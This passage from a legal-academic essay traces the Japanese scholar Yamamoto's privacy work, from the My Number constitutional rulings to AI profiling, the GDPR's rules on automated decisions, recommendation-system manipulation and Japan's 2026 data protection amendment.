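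The courts kept to the earlier approach. In May 2021 the Sendai High Court gave the first appeal ruling on My Number. According to Kobayashi's (小林) *いわゆるマイナンバー制度に関する憲法訴訟の一考察* (2021), the court asked whether the system infringed the freedom from improper disclosure or created a concrete danger of doing so. On 9 March 2023 the First Petty Bench of the Supreme Court of Japan dismissed the residents' appeal in *Case seeking an injunction, etc. against the use of My Number* (2023). According to Kobayashi's *いわゆる「マイナンバー制度」最高裁合憲判決に関する一考察* (2023), this was the Supreme Court's first decision on whether the system is constitutional.

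The Court repeated its 2008 formula and again did not adopt a right to control. It acknowledged that the linked data include many highly secret items, such as income and benefit histories. As in 2008, it looked for legal and technical defects that would create a concrete danger of improper disclosure, and found none. Murakami thinks such sensitive data called for a stricter test. The Court accepted efficiency, fairness and convenience as legitimate aims, but he would have required it to show that they were important.

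The judgment, like the Juki Net judgment before it, supports Yamamoto's method more than the right he argues for. His rivals can also cite it in their favor. Otonashi takes "without good reason" in the case law to mean "improperly", which turns the Court's freedom into a right to proper handling, and Murakami reads the 2023 judgment the same way. This reading adds less to the Court's words than a right of control does. In a 2017 article that Saito quotes, Yamamoto himself described the Court's "freedom in private life" as a freedom from state intrusion that has no close tie to individual dignity and yields whenever the state has a good reason.

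## From databases to AI: Yamamoto's writing since the book

Much of Yamamoto's later writing develops the book's point that peripheral information can reveal core facts. On 20 December 2017, three months after the book appeared, he presented his paper on the legal problems of profiling to a study group at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The paper moved from the book's subject of database design to software that draws conclusions about people from the data.

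### Inference as acquisition

In principle, Japan's data protection law forbids businesses from acquiring special-care personal information without the person's consent. This category includes beliefs, medical history and criminal record. Yamamoto's profiling paper describes a way around this rule, which he calls acquisition by detour. A business collects ordinary data, for which it needs no such consent, and uses software to infer the sensitive information.

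His standard example is the American retailer Target, which predicted which of its customers were pregnant. Suppose a Japanese drugstore did the same. A customer with a loyalty card buys unscented lotion, vitamin supplements and cotton wool. The store's software has found that earlier customers who bought these things often bought nappies some months later. It estimates an 85 percent chance that she is pregnant and sends her coupons for baby clothes. The store would have needed her consent to obtain her medical records from a clinic, but it has learned much the same thing from her shopping without asking her.

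Yamamoto would solve this by treating some AI predictions as acquisition, so that the store would need her consent before making them. To answer the objection that a prediction is not a fact, since she may not be pregnant, he borrows from the *After the Banquet* judgment, which also covered invented matters that readers might take for fact. In his fuller version of 2018, the rule covers highly accurate predictions of special-care information that people would be likely to take for fact when they saw them on a screen. This might include the software's score but would exclude a shop assistant's hunch.

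The analogy has weak points. The 1964 test was designed for a published novel, but if the software sends the coupons automatically, nobody might ever read the drugstore's score. Requiring accuracy also excludes convincing but unreliable predictions of illness, which could do just as much harm. The statutory definition, as Yamamoto quotes it in his 2021 slides, *プロファイリングと情報銀行*, includes medical history but does not mention pregnancy. Depression, another of his examples, fits it more easily.

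Yamamoto had proposed that inference is acquisition before the book came out, since two specialists in data protection law had responded to the idea by 2016. It is unconfirmed whether the book repeats it. Katsuya Uga wrote in his commentary on the statute that the idea raised an important question of interpretation, but he did not answer it. Shizuo Fujiwara generally denies that inference is acquisition, but he called Yamamoto's argument a valuable one from constitutional law and preferred not to rule it out for predictions of people's beliefs.

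### An undefended keep

At the end of the 2017 paper, Yamamoto compares Japanese data protection law to a castle with a well-fortified outer moat and an undefended keep. Lawmakers had worked hard to prevent leaks and restrict transfers to third parties. But he recalls, crediting Hiromitsu Takagi, that people had originally feared that others would collect, combine and analyze their information and so expose them without their knowledge. The restrictions on transfers were partly meant to prevent this, yet the law did not regulate profiling itself.

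Yamamoto concedes that leaving profiling unregulated once made some sense, because older profiling was less accurate and it was unclear how to regulate it. In June 2014 a government outline for reform listed profiling for further study, but the amendment that followed had no rules on it. Takechi (竹地, 2017) had made a similar complaint a few months before Yamamoto's paper. In *ビッグデータ時代におけるプロファイリングと労働者への脅威*, a study of the threat profiling poses to workers, Takechi found that Japan had barely addressed profiling compared with other countries. The complaint resembles Yamamoto's earlier criticism of "acquisition-time centrism" in police law.

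The one small exception was a guideline the ministry issued in April 2017, which told broadcasters to take care not to infer special-care information from viewing histories. Yamamoto regards this as Japan's first rule on profiling.

Yamamoto (2019), in *AI 時代のプライバシーとデータ保護*, then looked for ways to regulate profiling under the existing statute. A business must state the purposes for which it uses personal data as specifically as it can. He argued that a company predicting depression from purchases should therefore have to say so. If it did not, customers could demand that it stop using their data this way. He also proposed treating credit scores and similar results as special-care information, so that companies would need consent to pass them on.

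In the same paper, Yamamoto returns to the right to control one's own information and asks whether Japan should at last recognize it openly. He admits that people can't realistically decide on every disclosure. He suggests they could instead choose an "information bank", a trusted body that releases their data according to preferences they set. This indirect control resembles the book's "system control".

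### *AI and the Constitution*

In 2018 Yamamoto edited *AI and the Constitution* (AIと憲法), a collection for general readers, and wrote its introduction and first chapter. This account follows *効率性や経済合理性を「ほどほどに」統御するための公法学* (2019), a long review by Akemi Yokota, a specialist in administrative law, which shows how far the argument had by then moved beyond privacy.

Yamamoto divides the use of data into a cycle of five steps:

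1. A company or agency collects large amounts of data and pools them.
2. Software searches the pool for correlations and patterns of behavior.
3. It applies those patterns to one person's data to predict something about that person, which is the profiling itself.
4. Someone uses the prediction for a particular purpose, such as hiring or lending.
5. They follow up to see whether the prediction was right.

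The first two steps need not concern anyone in particular, but the third does. Yamamoto objects to it because it means judging a person by the statistics of a group. The Chicago police, for example, have used software to predict who may become involved in serious crime. It flags people, including some who have no intention of committing a crime, because they share characteristics with others.

Yamamoto thinks this conflicts with the principle of respect for the individual in Article 13. He takes the core of this principle to be freedom from being judged as a member of a group and the ability to design one's own life. In the 2017 paper, he had compared profiling to premodern society, where a person's status determined their prospects in advance.

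Employers and banks judged people by group long before they had AI, but Yamamoto argues that people tend to trust a computer's answer too much, and that relying on it is cheap even for those who know it may be wrong. He also worries about what happens when many organizations use such predictions, and illustrates this with an invented case adapted from the American scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale.

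A student applies for a job at a telecommunications company that scores applicants with AI. The company rejects the student, who learns that the software also considered social media and wonders whether the cause was an online friendship with a civic activist, or a "like" given years ago to a photograph of a foreign dissident. The next year the student applies again, and to two other companies that use the same system, but all three refuse. The first company will not explain its method because it is a trade secret. After years of low-paid work, the applicant asks a bank for a loan to start a business, and another scoring system rejects the request, again without reasons. Other people are in the same position, but contact with them is rumored to lower one's score, so the applicant avoids them.

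Yamamoto calls such a group of excluded people a "virtual slum". One would form only if many organizations used similar systems, one rejection contributed to later ones, and nobody gave reasons or a real chance to object. The scenario doesn't show how often this happens. It also extends the book's concern with democratic values to private companies, because people who don't know what lowers their score may avoid activists and dissidents to be safe.

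The right to control also creates a problem here. Predictions usually improve with more data, and when people withhold theirs, the remaining data may represent people like them poorly. Yamamoto's example is Boston, which used location data from residents' smartphones to find damaged roads. The city found that repairs would go mainly to richer areas, because fewer poor residents had smartphones. Those residents had not refused to take part, but people who refuse for privacy reasons could distort the data in the same way. Yokota compares this to vaccination, where individual refusals can undermine a benefit for everyone.

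Yamamoto's partial answer is to pool data in a form that does not identify anyone, at least for the first two steps. But the more characteristics a record contains, the easier it is to identify the person. He also doubts that all useful data should go into predictions about individuals. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that gave children born outside marriage a smaller inheritance, reasoning that children should not suffer for something they could not choose or change. Yamamoto sees a similar objection to using genetic data, even if it makes a prediction more accurate.

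### European remedies and Yokota's doubts

Yamamoto takes his main remedies from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which began to apply in 2018. Article 21 lets a person object to profiling. The organization must then stop unless it can show compelling legitimate grounds to continue, and it must always stop if the profiling is for direct marketing.

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but even then the person can ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Under official guidelines, the human who intervenes must have the authority to change the result, and an organization can't avoid the rule by having an employee approve every score as a formality. The organization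 must also explain the main factors behind the decision, though it need not disclose the whole algorithm.

These rules would help the applicant in the scenario, who could learn roughly what counted and ask a person to reconsider. Yamamoto praises them for requiring humans and AI to work together and make up for each other's weaknesses. But Article 22 does not apply if a recruiter sees the score and makes the final decision, however much the score influences it. Yamamoto's 2017 paper gives an American example of this problem. In 2016 Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consult the COMPAS risk score in sentencing, provided they received warnings about its limits and did not treat it as final. A comment in the *Harvard Law Review* argued that judges cannot assess the score's validity and are under strong pressure to use it, so they would come to depend on it.

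Yokota discussed the 2018 book with a research group on law and local politics, whose members raised a different objection. They argued that officials can be arbitrary, so impersonal processing may be an improvement when a statute sets both the conditions for a decision and its result. For example, a program that checks whether an applicant qualifies for a benefit would not favor the official's friends.

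Yokota replies that some circumstances cannot be turned into numbers, and that officials with discretion may have a duty to consider them. Even a much better AI could overlook people about whom little data exists. This is a good answer for discretionary decisions, but the objection remains strong for routine ones.

Yokota also asks what Article 22 is for. It might ensure that someone takes responsibility, that people can understand decisions about themselves, or that humans are judged by other humans. Only the third purpose always requires a human judge, since an official could take responsibility for a program's decisions, and a simple program might give clearer reasons than a person. Yamamoto's scenario mainly supports the second purpose, because the applicant suffers from not knowing the reasons, while his objection to group statistics is closer to the third. Yokota adds that even if a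 vendor explains a system to the officials who use it, the citizen affected may still not understand it.

### Platforms and generative AI

During the 2020s Yamamoto worked both on rules for profiling and on its use to influence people. His 2021 slides propose a category of "sensitive profiling" for information banks, covering predictions of illness, creditworthiness, suitability for a job, political beliefs and criminal tendencies. He suggested that the banks might refuse to handle predictions of criminal tendencies, or of political beliefs even with consent, and might keep genetic data out of sensitive profiling. For the other categories, he wanted strict consent, advance approval by an ethics board, regular checks for discrimination and a way to challenge results. These were points for discussion, but they apply the book's approach to AI because people would rely on the system's design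 and supervision as well as on their own consent.

His work on influence began with advertising. The 2019 paper describes a hypothetical company that detects a man's worry about his weight, arranges for him to see alarming health news for several days, and then shows him advertisements for diet products. The company uses his data to time the advertisements for when he is least able to decide calmly.

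In the February article *操作と言論* ("Manipulation and Speech"), Yamamoto (2026) applies the same concern to social media. He draws on David Strauss, whose work on preventive rules he had used in 2010. Strauss distinguishes persuasion, which appeals to reason, from manipulation, which bypasses it, and argues that freedom of speech protects persuasion because it respects the listener's autonomy. The American scholar Alec Peters uses this distinction to criticize the AI systems that recommend posts and videos. A newspaper editor can appeal only to readers' general tastes, but a recommendation system can profile each user and exploit their weaknesses without their noticing. Its designers also don't know exactly what it will show to whom, so its output reflects their judgment less than an editor's choices reflect the editor's. Yamamoto concludes that, on these arguments, such output deserves less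 constitutional protection than human editing.

Machine learning reportedly increased users' engagement by 30 to 50 percent, which is part of the evidence for manipulation. The increase alone doesn't prove it, since people might watch more because they like what they see. Peters answers that a dog also wants the treats its trainer uses to control it. The comparison shows that people can be manipulated with things they want, but it doesn't help distinguish a manipulative recommendation from a good one.

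The article returns to privacy when it discusses requests to remove personal information from the internet. In a 2017 case about Google, the Supreme Court held that a person could have search results removed if the interest in privacy *clearly* outweighed the reasons for showing them. In a 2022 case about posts on Twitter, the Court did not require the balance to be clear. Most commentators explain this by the different roles of the two services. Yamamoto suggests that another reason may be that Twitter's recommendation system is harder for humans to control and more manipulative, so its output has less value as speech. He thinks the same reasoning applies to chatbots. If courts agreed, privacy claims against AI output would become easier to win. His explanation of the Twitter case is somewhat strained, however, because the plaintiff wanted posts removed, not recommendations.

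Yamamoto's 2026 abstract for a Science Council of Japan conference, *Constitutional Law, "Faith", and Science*, adds that generative AI encourages people to hand over their thinking to machines. He calls for a "Constitution for Technology" to bring large technology companies under democratic control, and for law that recognizes how vulnerable people's autonomy is. The abstract is less closely related to the book, but he is still asking how law can protect self-determination by regulating the systems around people.

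### Japanese rules on profiling in 2026

By April 2025, eight experts, including Yamamoto, had submitted opinions on a review of the data protection statute. The Diet passed the resulting amendment on 10 July 2026. In *個人情報保護法ニュース No.22*, the lawyer Masayuki Watanabe (2026) explains its provisions and the debates over them.

The most disputed provision allows organizations to share personal data without consent for statistics and similar analysis, including some AI development. The government confirmed that this can cover unpublished medical histories with names attached. An opposition proposal to exclude special-care information failed. The organizations must publish what they are doing and use the data only for that purpose, and the analysis must not produce information about individuals. They may therefore study the purchases of 100,000 people, but the exception does not cover judging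 one person's creditworthiness or, in principle, scoring a job applicant.

The exception makes the first two steps of Yamamoto's cycle easier but does not extend to the third. This partly resembles his idea of pooling data about groups, although he wanted the pooled data not to identify anyone. The government intends to encourage organizations to remove or disguise identifying details, but the statute does not always require them to.

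However, the limits on this exception do not ban profiling in general. The drugstore in the earlier example already has its customers' purchase records, so it doesn't need the exception to predict who is pregnant. The amendment does not settle whether such a prediction counts as acquisition, and Watanabe lists the regulation of highly accurate profiling among the main issues for a later review. The main provisions must take effect by 16 July 2028, and reviews are due every three years after that, so the first could come as late as 2031.

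The amendment does strengthen people's control over facial recognition data. They will generally be able to demand that a business stop using such data even if the business has broken no rule. Practical guidance is still limited for AI in hiring, the setting of Yamamoto's scenario. In January, Takano (高野), Bain and colleagues (2026) observed in *人材評価における AI プロファイリングの活用* that there had been too little discussion of how employers should govern its use, and proposed measures that companies could adopt themselves.
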